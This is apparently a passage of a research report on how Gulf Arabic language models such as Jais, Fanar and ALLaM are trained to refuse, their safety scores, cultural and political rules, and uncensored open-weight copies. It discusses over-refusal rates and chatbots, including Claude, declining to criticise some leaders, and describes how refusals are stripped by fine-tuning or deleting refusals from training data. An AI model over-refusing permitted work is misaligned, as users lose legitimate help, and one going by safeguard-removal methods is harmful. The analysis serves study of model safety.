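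A developer who starts from a finished chat model does not have to teach it to follow instructions, but further training may weaken its existing refusals. Keeping some English in the training text may help preserve them. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) found in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* that leaving English out made models quickly lose some of their ability to learn from examples in a prompt. They did not measure refusals, so any safety benefit is a guess.

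The evidence is better for mixing refusals into the new training data. Nikkumbh's team added five copies of 47 refusals that the original model had written. In two repeat runs, this lowered the share of flagged Korean answers to 6.2%, close to the original 5.2%. Over-refusal in English rose from 9.6% to about 15%, the same kind of drawback that Zbib's team saw in Llama and Qwen. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also found that small sets of safety examples can preserve refusals, and that they work best when they cover many kinds of harm. For an Arabic model, it would make sense to include dialect and Arabizi among those examples, along with harmless requests in the same forms.

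No published study appears to have taken a safety-tuned, English-centred chat model, trained it further on harmless Arabic, and measured B and H in both languages before and after. Developers who adapt such models could run this comparison, since they have both versions.

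## How Gulf developers say they make their models safe

Technical reports and model cards are the main evidence on how Gulf models learn to refuse, because only the developers know what went into their training data. The developers also choose and run the tests, and they have a model to promote, so their descriptions of training are more useful than their scores. The scores are still informative where two documents disagree.

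### Jais 2: insults and accusatory questions

The first Jais models, from 2023, had up to 30 billion parameters. Jais 2 models were trained from scratch and have 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. According to *Jais 2*, the team prepared two sets of safety data, both for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The first set is about offensive language. The Jais Team combined 30 public datasets of Arabic text and kept 205,125 samples, many from social media. A model would learn little from a bare label such as "offensive", so the team had a second model write a short explanation in Modern Standard Arabic of why each sentence was or was not offensive. The second model received the original label and had to state whether it agreed. The team removed the sentences on which it disagreed, and 136,393 examples remained after this and other cleaning.

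Discarding every disagreement removes wrong labels. It probably also removes insults that the second model failed to recognise, some of which will have been in dialect.

Recognising offensive language is also a different skill from recognising a harmful request, since a request for help with fraud can be polite and a question about what a slur means may be harmless. When the team asked models to label AraSafe prompts as safe or harmful, Jais 2 70B was right 88.3% of the time. The much smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 94.0%, and an older Jais model adapted from Llama 2 scored 91.4%. These results show no clear benefit from the 136,393 examples on this task.

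The second set contains 116,000 synthetic questions and answers, about 50,000 on general harms and 66,000 on regional subjects. The team started from the categories in the test by Ashraf and colleagues, keeping the five general ones, such as misinformation and malicious uses, and splitting the eight regional ones into 25. Each of the 30 categories had its own instructions for what a safe answer should look like. The team wanted the questions to be difficult or accusatory, so that the model would learn to answer calmly when a user attacks someone or something.

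Building training data around a test's categories makes a high score on that test less informative, but Jais 2 70B's score was not especially high. It gave safe answers to 82.8% of the general questions, compared with 80.0% for an earlier 30-billion-parameter Jais, 85.5% for ALLaM 7B and 88.2% for Fanar 9B. Jais 2 also did poorly on SalamahBench, where the 8-billion-parameter version was the least safe of the seven models tested in MSA.

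After SFT, the team trained Jais 2 with DPO on more than 200,000 pairs of answers. The team says the pairs covered areas such as general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following. Safety is not on that list, though the list may be incomplete. The team reports that DPO improved instruction following and general chat quality, but gives no safety scores from before and after this training.

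### A system prompt worth seven points

The team also wrote a system prompt for Jais 2 and ran the Ashraf test with and without it. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-5 judged safe:

| Questions | 8B, no prompt | 8B, with prompt | 70B, no prompt | 70B, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80.8 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 88.0 |
| Regional, government view | 90.2 | 93.8 | 88.7 | 99.1 |
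| Regional, opposition view | 95.0 | 98.4 | 93.3 | 99.8 |
| Average | 88.7 | 92.2 | 88.3 | 95.6 |

The larger model's seven-point gain is impressive for a few paragraphs that require no training. Most of the gain comes from the regional questions, where unsafe answers almost disappeared. On the general questions, the share of unsafe answers fell by less than a third, from 17.2% to 12.0%.

The prompt's wording probably explains this difference. Its Arabic part tells the model to stay completely neutral on political and cultural subjects and to give short, general answers without details or mention of any parties or viewpoints. The judge's revised checklist for regional questions rewards almost exactly this behavior. A company may reasonably want its chatbot to behave this way, but the regional gain is poor evidence of how it handles requests involving weapons or fraud. The general questions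 are better evidence of that, and on them the prompt added four or five points.

The prompt also has an English part, and the two differ in ways that could matter:

| Instruction | Arabic part | English part |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmful or illegal help | Yes, in general terms | Yes, naming explosives, toxic agents, weapons, cyberattacks and fraud |
| Keep the rules when a user asks the model to ignore them | Yes | No |
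| Stay neutral on politics and culture | Yes | No |
| Protect personal data | No | Yes |
| Offer a safe alternative when refusing | No | Yes |

The rule about users who ask the model to ignore its instructions is a direct defence against jailbreaks, and it appears only in Arabic. The differences may not matter much if the model always receives both parts, but the team does not say whether it does.

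The prompt may also make the model too cautious. Its English part instructs the model to refuse medical, legal and other high-stakes advice beyond general information, which could lead it to refuse ordinary questions. The test cannot detect this because the checklist for regional questions counts refusals as safe, so an overcautious model would still score well. Measuring B with and without the prompt would show whether this happens, but the team reports no such figures.

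A company that downloads Jais 2 can leave out the prompt, in which case the scores without it apply. The wording is public, though, so developers can copy it and adapt it to their own service.

### The safety data in Jais 3

For Jais 3, the team used five sets of safety data in SFT. *Jais 3* gives their sizes:

| Set | Examples | Share of SFT tokens | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 47,500 | 0.07% | Arabic, English |
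| Inherited from Jais 2 | 115,800 | 0.10% | Arabic |
| Religious and regional safety | 15,600 | 0.03% | Arabic, English |
| The model's own identity | 79,300 | 0.03% | 26 languages, Arabizi |
| National leadership | 600 | under 0.01% | Arabic, English |

Together they make up about 0.22% of the tokens, or roughly 92 million, and about 1.2% of the examples. The token share is lower because safety answers are short, while much of the other data consists of long documents and records of software use. The small share is not worrying in itself, because in experiments by Zbib and colleagues, 320 refusals were enough to make some models refuse nearly everything. What the examples cover probably matters more than their token count.

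Most of the general set is translated from Nemotron Safety v2, a public set of safety examples. The team translated it with Gemma 4 31B, kept about a third of the data in English, and removed the 3.4% of examples that failed translation checks. Native speakers also wrote about 5,800 harmful prompts in MSA to cover requests that a translated set would miss, and the team generated safe answers to them. Reviewers failed to agree on only 27 of these, or about 0.5%. This high agreement is a good sign for quality, but it also suggests that the set has few borderline requests, for which a model most needs examples.

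The religious and regional set is smaller but better designed. It began with 1,761 prompts that an earlier Jais model had answered unsafely or inaccurately. The team generated twelve variants of each prompt, including adversarial versions that the model should refuse and harmless questions on the same topic that it should answer. Without the harmless questions, the model could learn to refuse the whole topic.

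A single judge model approved only 38.9% of the synthetic answers in this set. It flagged more than 10,000 factual errors and about 1,400 answers that complied with an unsafe request. The team then required approval from two judge models of different families.

The team describes this two-judge rule only for the religious and regional set, about 6% of the safety examples. It mentions no comparable check on the largest safety set, the 115,800 examples from Jais 2, which are also synthetic. The team may have run one without reporting it, but if it didn't, the model could have learned wrong or unsafe answers from some of those examples.

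The identity set teaches Jais 3 to give its own name and maker correctly. The model needed this training because it started out as K2 Horizon and learned partly from text written by other assistants. The set makes up almost a third of the safety examples but does nothing to prevent harmful answers.

Of the five sets, only the one that teaches Jais 3 to state its name lists Arabizi among its languages. The harmful prompts written by native speakers are in Modern Standard Arabic, and the team does not specify the variety of Arabic in the other sets. Jais 3 may therefore have learned to state its name in Arabizi without seeing any harmful requests written that way.

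Jais 3 should be able to read such a request, though. Translation and conversion between Arabic script and Arabizi make up 3.9% of the SFT tokens, about 17 times as much as safety data. On tests of converting between the scripts, the largest Jais 3 scored 85 out of 100 for Egyptian and 96 for Moroccan, while ALLaM 7B scored 40 and 32. Another 5,131 SFT examples train the model to work out what a user meant despite typos, words run together or dialect mixed into MSA.

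If models fail to refuse in Arabizi mainly because they do not work out the meaning first, Jais 3 may refuse more often than older models, even without Arabizi safety data. That makes it a good model for testing this explanation, but the team's safety results do not give a separate figure for Arabizi.

### Training after the safety data

Two more stages follow SFT, and neither is about safety. The first is a short round of preference training that stops the model from repeating text endlessly. The second is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check: instruction following, mathematics, code, Arabic grammar and adding vowel marks.

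Training a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. K2 Horizon was already a finished chat model when the team began training it on Arabic text, so it may have lost some of its original refusals then. The stages after SFT could also have weakened the refusals that SFT added.

The final models refuse harmful requests fairly reliably, so any damage was either small or repaired. The team compares K2 Horizon and the intermediate versions of Jais 3 on other skills but doesn't include them in the safety results. K2 Horizon is public and the team has released the weights from every stage of Jais 3, so anyone can test them on the same harmful and harmless prompts in both languages. This would show how adapting a finished chat model to Arabic affects its refusals.

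The team also tested Jais 3 with and without its system prompt on several red-teaming sets. Neither of the report's safety sections gives the results, so it is unclear whether the prompt helps Jais 3 as much as the earlier prompt helped Jais 2.

### Fanar and ALLaM

According to Abdelnasser and colleagues, Fanar's developers trained the model with several rounds of SFT, followed by DPO. The later SFT rounds used better and more nuanced examples and a lower learning rate, so that each example changed the model less. Abdelnasser and colleagues read the published methods for both Fanar and ALLaM as emphasising cultural and linguistic fit, without explicit training against particular kinds of harm.

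That is an outsider's reading of the developers' documents, which may leave out methods they used. The first Fanar already refused most harmful prompts before Zbib's team tuned it, so it must have learned to refuse either from its developers' own examples or from a model they built on. The developers describe how they trained their classifier, FanarGuard, in much more detail.

HUMAIN's model card for ALLaM 7B gives only the total amounts of supervised fine-tuning and preference data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of either concerns safety. HUMAIN plans to release the weights of humain-m3 only after safety training, but the plan includes no details of the method.

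Models with more detailed public safety documentation are not necessarily safer. In SalamahBench, ALLaM 2 was much safer than Jais 2 8B, although the Jais Team has published far more about its safety data. Documentation is still valuable because it lets outsiders look for the cause of a failure. They can see that much of Jais 2's safety data was about offensive language and regional politics, but they can only guess why ALLaM did better.

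### The four families on the same tests

The Jais Team ran models from all four Gulf families through the same safety tests. The table gives some of the results in percent:

| Model | AraSafe, harmful prompts refused (Arabic) | HarmBench, harmful requests refused (English) | XSTest, correct responses (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 91.1 |
| Jais 2 70B | 88.1 | 71.0 | 92.0 |
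| Jais 3 7B | 92.4 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Jais 3 32B | 93.1 | 97.5 | 92.7 |
| Jais 3 375B | 93.5 | 98.0 | 93.6 |
| Fanar 1 9B | 95.8 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Fanar 2 27B | 94.5 | 59.3 | 89.6 |
| ALLaM 7B | 94.1 | 92.0 | 89.1 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 87.8 | 70.8 | 90.0 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 88.2 | 55.5 | 89.1 |

Jais 3 clearly improves on Jais 2, especially in English. In Arabic the gain is about three to five points, and model size makes little difference. Even the smallest Jais 3, with 0.9 billion parameters, refused 92.4% of the AraSafe prompts. Differences of a point or less mean little, because the team found that some prompts get a safe answer in one run and an unsafe one in the next.

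Fanar 1 and ALLaM refused more harmful Arabic prompts than any Jais 3 model. Whether that makes them better depends on how often they also refuse harmless prompts. The Jais Team left out AraSafe's nearly 11,000 harmless prompts because it was measuring compliance with harmful requests. Zbib's team included them and found that Fanar refused 29% and ALLaM 19%. Jais 3 has no comparable figure, so it could be better balanced than the other two or just slightly weaker on safety.

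The only test of over-refusal is XSTest, which is in English. It has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. The team reports a single score for all 450, which combines refusals of safe prompts with answers to unsafe ones. The largest Jais 3 got 29 prompts wrong, so its over-refusal rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of those prompts were safe, to 11.6%, if all of them were. Separate scores for the safe and unsafe prompts would have shown the rate in English, but measuring it in Arabic would require a new run on AraSafe's harmless prompts.

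The team defines the HarmBench refusal rate as the share of requests that a model does not meaningfully fulfil, which is 100% minus the ASR rather than H, so a confused reply would count as a refusal. The AraSafe refusal rates may also include replies that are not refusals. On the same 1,254 harmful prompts, Zbib's team measured refusal rates of 74.7% for the first Fanar and 86.2% for ALLaM, while this team reported 95.8% and 94.1%. The 21-point gap for Fanar is far larger than any difference between Jais 3 and its competitors, so scores from the two studies should not be ranked together.

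The results for Fanar 2 may be too low. In the Jais Team's tests, it scored 34% on questions about Arab culture, while the older and smaller Fanar 1 scored 77%. It also scored 10 out of 100 for its second replies in short Arabic conversations, compared with 62 for Fanar 1. Such large drops suggest a problem with how the team ran the model, which could also have affected its HarmBench score. SalamahBench found only a small difference between the two versions.

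The table's Falcon results are for Falcon-H1, TII's general line, not the later Falcon-H1-Arabic models. The low English scores are a reason to test the Arabic models, but they do not show how safe those models are. Results also vary between Falcon versions, since Falcon H1R refused nearly all the harmful prompts in SalamahBench.

### One team, two sets of scores

The Jais Team tested several of these models on regional questions twice, once for each report. The models have the same names both times, but the scores do not match. Each cell gives the percentage of safe answers from the government's viewpoint and then from the opposition's:

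| Model | In the Jais 2 report | In the Jais 3 report |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 93.9 / 96.0 | 61.1 / 63.7 |
| Fanar 1 9B | 97.4 / 99.3 | 94.5 / 97.7 |
| Jais 2 8B | 90.2 / 95.0 | 85.9 / 94.3 |
| Jais 2 70B | 88.7 / 93.3 | 83.4 / 88.7 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 84.8 / 92.7 | 93.9 / 95.7 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 83.8 / 93.6 | 93.3 / 97.7 |

ALLaM's score fell by more than 30 points while both Falcon models' scores rose, whereas a stricter judge would have lowered every score. Judging by its percentages, the second test seems to have used about 750 contested questions, compared with around 3,000 in the original. The team may also have used a different revision of ALLaM. Neither report gives enough information to separate these causes.

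On this test, most Jais 3 models scored above 98% from both viewpoints, better than any other Gulf model in the same run. The improvement over Jais 2 is probably real. But the inherited training data follows the categories of the original test, and a change in set-up can evidently shift a model's score by 30 points. The scores suggest only that Jais 3 has learned to give the kind of careful answer this test accepts.

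All of these scores come from models in their high-effort mode, where those that can reason at length do so before answering. Jais 3 also has a low-effort mode, in which it is much less cautious in at least one way. On a set of difficult factual questions in Arabic, the largest model with high effort admitted that it did not know in 77% of the cases where it failed to give a correct answer. With low effort, the rate was below 3% for every size of Jais 3. Refusals may hold up better, but a company that uses the low-effort mode should test them separately.

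Jais 3 can run commands, search the web and edit files, but its safety tests are based on its written answers, and the results include no harmful tasks carried out with those tools. The results for Arabic cover only plain requests, not jailbreaks.

### How much is inherited from English

Abdelnasser and colleagues argue that safety in current Arabic models is largely inherited from English-centred practice. They mainly criticise Fanar and ALLaM, and the current version of their paper predates Jais 3. The Jais reports are detailed enough to check their claim against.

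The charge does not hold for regional subjects. About 66,000 of the examples inherited from Jais 2 concern the Arab world, and the religious, regional and leadership sets add about 16,000 more. Together with the 5,800 prompts written by native speakers, these make up roughly half of Jais 3's safety examples, excluding the identity set. English datasets would not have supplied most of this material.

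The charge is much more accurate for ordinary harms such as violence, fraud and weapons. Jais 3 has close to 100,000 examples in its general categories, and native speakers wrote the prompts for at most about 6% of them. Roughly 42,000 come from the public set that the team translated or kept in English. A model generated most of the rest, using categories from a test whose general questions were originally in Chinese. HarmBench and the checks for over-refusal are in English.

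Translated data can be useful for safety training. Training on machine-translated MSA raised H in all five models that Zbib's team tuned, and Jais 3 refuses more than 90% of harmful prompts written by Arabic speakers. But translation normally produces MSA, not the Arabic that people type every day. The Jais Team's own work has focused mostly on what the model should say about the region, and much less on whether it recognises ordinary harmful requests in everyday Arabic.

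## Religion, culture and politics in the safety rules

Jais 3's safety data includes separate sets on religious and regional subjects and on the UAE's leaders. FanarGuard scores every answer for cultural fit as well as for harm, and a quarter of the ASAS test concerns Islamic and Arab values. So Gulf safety rules also govern how a model talks about polygamy, apostasy or a president. People who agree that a chatbot should not help build a bomb may still disagree about how it should handle these subjects.

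### Three lists of sensitive subjects

The largest category in ASAS, with about 203 of the 801 prompts, is respect for Islamic and Arab cultural, religious and social values. It covers religious accuracy, political bias, human rights in Arab countries and local customs. Abed and colleagues consider these subjects poorly covered in global safety datasets.

Fatehkia and colleagues publish a much more specific list for FanarGuard, with 27 topics in eight groups. They started from answers that users of Fanar's chat service had flagged as conflicting with Arab norms, sorted these complaints into themes, and then added topics for broader coverage. The list does not distinguish the topics that came from complaints from those the researchers added.

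The *Jais 3* training data on religion and regional subjects started from prompts on Islamic and UAE-related topics that an earlier Jais model had answered badly. Two further sets cover the UAE's leadership and the model's identity.

For comparison, the ML Commons list that SalamahBench draws on has twelve hazards: violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content and unqualified professional advice.

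| Subject | ASAS culture category | FanarGuard topics | Jais 3 safety sets | Closest ML Commons hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Religious accuracy, respect for Islamic values | Blasphemy laws, apostasy, freedom of religion, Islamophobia, predestination | Islamic topics that an earlier model got wrong | Hate, if the answer attacks believers |
| Family and gender | Social values, customs | Marriage and divorce, polygamy, male guardianship, inheritance, women's education and work | No separate set | None |
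| Food, health and the body | Customs | Halal and haram food, abortion, contraception, cosmetic surgery, mercy killing | No separate set | Professional advice or self-harm, in some cases |
| Sexuality | Mostly in a separate category on sexual content | Homosexuality and LGBTQ+ subjects | No separate set | Sexual content, if explicit |
| Law and politics | Political bias, human rights in Arab countries | Islamic criminal law, Islamic government, secularism, religious leaders | UAE-related topics, UAE leadership, regional politics inherited from Jais 2 | Defamation, if the answer makes false claims about a person |
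| The model itself | None | None | Its name, maker and nature | None |

FanarGuard's topic list includes little about politics. The group called "political and geopolitical sensitivity" contains only relations between faiths and the role of religious leaders, and none of the 27 topics is about rulers, elections, corruption or protest. Fatehkia's team added 84 regional questions from the Ashraf dataset, some of them political, to its test of the filter. But the training prompts came from the topic list, which suggests that FanarGuard learned much more about religion and family life than about criticism of governments.

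ASAS explicitly includes politics but does not specify which political answers are unsafe. An answer that accuses an Arab government of torture and one that denies well-documented torture could both fail a rule about "political biases" and "human rights". The raters had to decide which answers were unsafe, using the same four severity levels they applied to answers about weapons.

### Why politics fits the general list badly

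Most of the MLCommons hazards involve either a harmful use of the answer or an identifiable victim. Testers in Riyadh and Toronto will usually agree on whether a text explains how to make a weapon or reveals someone's home address.

A sentence about a king can be ordinary journalism in one country and a crime in another, so two careful testers can label its political sensitivity differently without either being wrong. Accordingly, Abdelnasser's team found no recognised hazard category for the political questions in the Ashraf dataset.

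The closest categories, defamation and hate, do not cover all criticism of officials or religion. Defamation requires a false claim, so an accurate account of a minister's corruption would not qualify. Hate covers abuse of Muslims for being Muslim, but not a polite argument against a Muslim belief. Some readers would still consider that argument blasphemous, and the general list has no category for blasphemy.

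A developer who wants to restrict such answers has to write extra rules. The Jais Team did this even outside its safety data. For example, when it screened translations, it flagged "sectarianism" separately from hate and racism, which makes sense in a region where tensions between Sunni and Shia Muslims have contributed to wars.

### What Jais 3 learned to say

The religious and regional set teaches Jais 3 to refuse adversarial prompts and to answer harmless ones on the same topic. The team describes the original failures as unsafe or inaccurate, a category that covers both a wrong ruling on fasting and, presumably, mockery of the Prophet. In the first review, factual errors outnumbered answers to unsafe requests by about seven to one, so much of this safety work was about accuracy. Two judge models approved the new answers, but the team does not publish their instructions for this set. Outsiders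 therefore cannot tell, for example, whether an accurate but unflattering answer about a UAE policy would have passed.

The leadership set consists of factual questions about the UAE's leaders. Its only effect may be to stop the model from inventing facts about living people, which would be useful in any country. But it covers no other country's leaders, and the team lists it under safety because it considers national leadership a sensitive subject in the region.

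Ordinary political knowledge comes from another part of the training data. The team generated questions about all 22 Arab League members, covering politics among other subjects, and used 1.37 million of the examples. It filtered out refusals, so a model trained on this data should at least not treat politics as off limits.

For the legal data, the team built about 10,000 questions from public sources, including legislation and court rulings from Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, but filtered out those on "sensitive political or sectarian topics". It doesn't define these topics or report how many questions it removed. The filtering may lead the model to give less reliable answers about, say, a press law than about a tenancy law, though it doesn't teach the model to refuse. Users would find this harder to notice than a refusal, because the model would still answer.

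The identity set is meant to stop Jais from identifying itself as another assistant, a reasonable goal but one unrelated to religion or politics. A judge model checked one large batch of training text for other assistants naming themselves, and 81% of the cases it confirmed named ChatGPT. Without correction, Jais might tell users that OpenAI had made it, and they would then blame or trust the wrong company.

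### Is it OK to eat frog meat?

Fatehkia and colleagues use this question to argue for local rules. Their example answer, that frog meat is safe to eat and a delicacy, is accurate about food safety and falls under none of the twelve general hazards.

Someone in Doha who asks whether something is "OK" may well be asking whether their religion allows it. If the model treats this as a question about health and says "yes", a Muslim who takes the answer at face value could break a religious rule without meaning to. FanarGuard's judge models are instructed to give the lowest cultural score to answers that encourage behaviour widely seen as inappropriate in the region.

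General safety training does not seem to teach a filter to score cultural fit as human raters do. When Fatehkia's team trained versions of FanarGuard without the cultural data, the intraclass correlation between their cultural scores and those of human raters was 0.15 or lower, compared with 0.39 to 0.54 for the full versions.

Refusing to answer would be no better. A good reply would say that properly cooked frog meat is safe and that most schools of Sunni law forbid eating it. It might add that the Maliki school, the main one in North Africa, has traditionally been more permissive. The religious answer therefore differs between a Moroccan and a Saudi user, and a Christian in Beirut may want only the health information.

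FanarGuard's scoring rules could penalise that fuller reply. Its judges were told to give a 5 to answers that strongly respect religious and cultural expectations, and a 3 to answers that balance conflicting values "without clear deference to regional norms". Because only the lowest score counted, one strict judge could lower a balanced answer's score to 2. A service that blocks everything below 3 would then withhold similar answers.

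This matters little for frog meat, but the same instructions applied to apostasy, women's inheritance and male guardianship. On those topics, a filter trained this way could block an even-handed account and pass one that gives only the traditional view. Fatehkia's team does not report how often this happens. Scoring balanced and one-sided answers to the same questions would measure it, and seems the most important missing test of FanarGuard.

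### Does the Lebanese government overlook corruption?

In the political case, the people who want different answers live in the same country. For the Ashraf test's question about corruption in Lebanon, MBZUAI describes the opposition's concern as a denial of corruption and the government's as language that could incite unrest. Here is how four invented answers would probably fare under those two concerns and the general hazard list:

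| Invented answer | Government's concern | Opposition's concern | General hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, the government is fighting corruption." | Safe | Unsafe | None |
| "Yes, and people should fill the streets until it falls." | Unsafe | Safe | None, unless it calls for violence |
| "Investigators have alleged the following, and officials have replied as follows." | Safe | Safe | None |
| "I can't discuss this." | Safe | Safe | None |

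The third answer is clearly the most useful, yet a refusal gets the same score. A neutral answer also misleads the reader if it gives the official denial equal space when the evidence for corruption is overwhelming. Neither viewpoint's checklist tests for this.

In the Jais Team's regional results, every model had a lower safety score from the government's viewpoint than from the opposition's. Fanar 2 had one of the widest gaps, at 75% against 94%. When these models took a side, they apparently offended governments more often than critics. If Gulf developers had simply trained their models to repeat official positions, one would expect the opposite.

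These scores support only limited conclusions. Fanar 2's low score may come from a problem with how the team ran the model. The scores also combine questions about many countries, so a Qatari model could answer questions about Lebanon bluntly, not answer those about Qatar, and still have an acceptable average.

### The laws in the background

All three countries have laws under which some answers could cause legal trouble for whoever publishes them:

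- Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for producing or sending online material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy.
- The UAE's 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime makes it an offence to publish material online with the aim of mocking the state, its institutions or its founding leaders, or damaging their reputation.
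- Qatar's 2014 cybercrime law penalises false news meant to endanger the state, and also content that violates "social values or principles".

These laws predate ChatGPT. They plainly apply to a person who posts a chatbot's satirical poem about a ruler, but it is less clear whether the developer would be liable if the chatbot wrote the same poem in a private chat. That uncertainty gives a cautious developer a reason to keep the chatbot from writing it.

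Official guidance on AI is vaguer. In its ethics principles, SDAIA, the Saudi agency where ALLaM began, asks developers to base systems on fundamental human rights and cultural values, but does not specify what to do when the two conflict. The UAE's 2024 AI charter includes compliance with applicable laws among its principles.

The ASAS and FanarGuard papers and the safety section of *Jais 3* do not cite a particular law as the reason for any rule. ASAS comes closest by including "lawful information" in its definition of a safe answer, but it does not specify which country's law applies. The terms of use for Jais 3 also prohibit uses that violate applicable laws. The laws may well have influenced what developers treat as sensitive, but that is a guess the documents do not confirm.

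### Political answers from chatbots

Ashraf's team asked Jais political questions through its web service in 2024. There appears to be no published test of whether Humain Chat, Fanar or Jais treats its own country's rulers differently from other leaders.

Press coverage of Humain Chat has mostly been about its ownership and marketing. According to The New Arab's *Halal-GPT* (2025), HUMAIN launched the app in August 2025 as "fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage". Gizmodo repeated Bloomberg's suggestion that the app might comply with Saudi censorship requests, since a government agency had started the project. This is a fair suspicion about a state-owned service, but it is based on who runs the app rather than on any of the app's answers.

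The evidence is better for an American model, Anthropic's Claude. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published a study of how chatbots respond to requests to criticise national leaders. In one example, reported by WCBI's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), which draws on Associated Press reporting, Claude agreed to make a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but declined to make one about Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Thailand's king or China's leader. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes major models in general as likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders.

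A paired comparison like this is persuasive because only the leader changes between requests, but it does not show why the responses differ. The difference could arise without any government asking for it. The models may have learned from text in which criticism of these leaders is rare or comes with warnings about punishment. Developers may also have trained them to avoid requests that could put a user in danger.

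Choosing an American model over a Gulf one may therefore not help an Arabic speaker who wants to criticise the Saudi crown prince. Researchers could run this test on the Gulf services by requesting the same pamphlet, in Arabic and in English, about the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE and about several European leaders. A large difference between a chatbot's responses about its own country's rulers and those about the other leaders would be much stronger evidence of censorship than anything now available.

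### Respect or censorship?

Developers can defend local rules on the grounds that no model is neutral. Fatehkia and colleagues point out that models learn mostly from text in English and other widely used languages, which carries Western assumptions. A model without Arab rules would therefore follow Western ones by default, and its users never agreed to those. Fatehkia and colleagues also argue that people may forgive a factual error but feel insulted by an answer that violates their norms. On the day HUMAIN announced its chat app, its chief executive made a commercial version of this case, saying that competitive technologies can take root in "our language, our infrastructures and our values", L'Orient Today reported.

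This argument is convincing for the frog question, where local knowledge lets the model give the user more information, but weaker where the rule takes information away. A list built from user complaints will also lean towards the norms of the people who complain. Someone relieved to get a frank answer about leaving Islam, for example, has no reason to report it and may have good reasons not to draw attention to it.

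Critics object mainly to the word "safety". If one score covers refusals both to explain a nerve agent and to criticise a prince, a government can restrict speech and present the result as responsible engineering. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, adds that refusals like Claude's extend censorship beyond the countries that impose it. A user in Paris, for example, is refused a pamphlet that French law allows.

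A Gulf developer could reply that every country limits some speech and that a company has to obey the law where it operates. It could also say that its rules are mostly about balance, since an even-handed answer about repression from either viewpoint passes the revised test on which Jais 3 does so well. This reply has some merit, and the published documents contain no instruction to praise a ruler or deny an abuse. But obeying a law is different from preventing harm, and a developer can comply without presenting the restrictions as harm prevention. It could publish the political subjects on which its model limits its answers, name the law that requires this, and lift the restriction for users elsewhere.

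The complaint that these rules overlook differences among Arabs has the clearest support. Fatehkia's team states that it did not try to model variation between Arab communities and looked for points of sharp contrast with the West. One effect is that the instructions for generating culturally suitable answers mention Islamic, Christian and Jewish principles, while the instructions for scoring them give only Islamic examples under religion. The three people who rated the test answers all had doctorates in the social sciences, and none of them lived in the Gulf. Even they disagreed a good deal. Among the 17 answers that divided them most, four concerned matters open to debate, and three answered factual questions on sensitive subjects that some raters may not have wanted to assess.

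The researchers argue in their defence that a first filter has to start somewhere, and that people agree more easily on broad contrasts than on the differences between, say, Tunis and Riyadh. More local data would help with part of this problem. About 70% of Jais 3's country questions are in the dialect of the country they concern, so the model has at least been trained on Tunisian and Saudi customs separately. Yuxia Wang, one of the researchers behind the Ashraf test, also favours smaller models built for particular groups.

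But Wang warns against assuming that people who write in a language share the culture associated with it, and smaller models would not remove that problem. Two neighbours in Beirut can write the same dialect and want opposite answers about religion or the government. A setting that each user controls would work better for them than a more precise guess about what Lebanese people think. FanarGuard's adjustable threshold is a step in that direction, but whoever runs the service controls it.

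## Copies of Gulf models with the safeguards removed

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out its filter and system prompt, and can change the model itself so that it rarely refuses. People who publish these altered copies usually call them "uncensored". Several uncensored copies of Falcon models are public, but there appear to be none of Jais.

### Why safety tuning cannot bind whoever holds the weights

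Safety tuning changes the same parameters that store a model's grammar and knowledge, so the developer cannot lock the safeguards separately. Someone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing, or suppress the internal pattern linked to refusal. Further training can also weaken refusals by accident. The developer cannot see these changes on another person's computer or recall the copy.

Developers often publish a base version alongside the chat model, and it has little to remove because it has had no safety tuning. TII published *Falcon-H1-7B-Base* this way, and the developers of the first Jais offered Inception's *Jais 13B* as a base model for others to fine-tune. However, base models are worse at following instructions than chat models.

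Safeguards outside the weights are even easier to lose. Inception42's model card, *Jais-13b-chat*, describes a safety prompt as one of the model's "extra guardrails". In the download, this prompt is a paragraph in the sample code that the user has to place before each question. It warns the model that users may try to trick it and instructs it not to say bad things about anything. The developers' own web service added keyword filters and separate classifiers.

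Unlike most releases, *Jais 3* makes the weights from every training stage public. The earliest weights predate the safety examples used in supervised fine-tuning, so any refusals they produce carried over from K2 Horizon. Someone who wanted an Arabic model with weaker refusals could start from these weights. The added risk is probably small, because people can modify the finished model too.

### Uncensored copies of Falcon

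On 31 May 2023, TII made Falcon 40B free for commercial use under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to AIwire's *Technology Innovation Institute’s Falcon 40B Spearheads Open-Source AI Movement, Removes Royalty Barriers* (2023). Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon-7b* (2023), an uncensored model based on the smaller Falcon 7B, appeared the next day on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to the model's upload history.

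The same publisher, Cognitive Computations, released a larger version, *WizardLM Uncensored Falcon 40b*. It trained Falcon 40B on WizardLM, a set of instructions and answers, after deleting answers that contained refusals or moralising. Falcon 40B was a base model, so the publisher was leaving safeguards out more than removing TII's. Its stated aim was to let others add whatever alignment they wanted. The model's page compares it to a knife, a gun, a lighter and a car, and makes users responsible for what they do with it.

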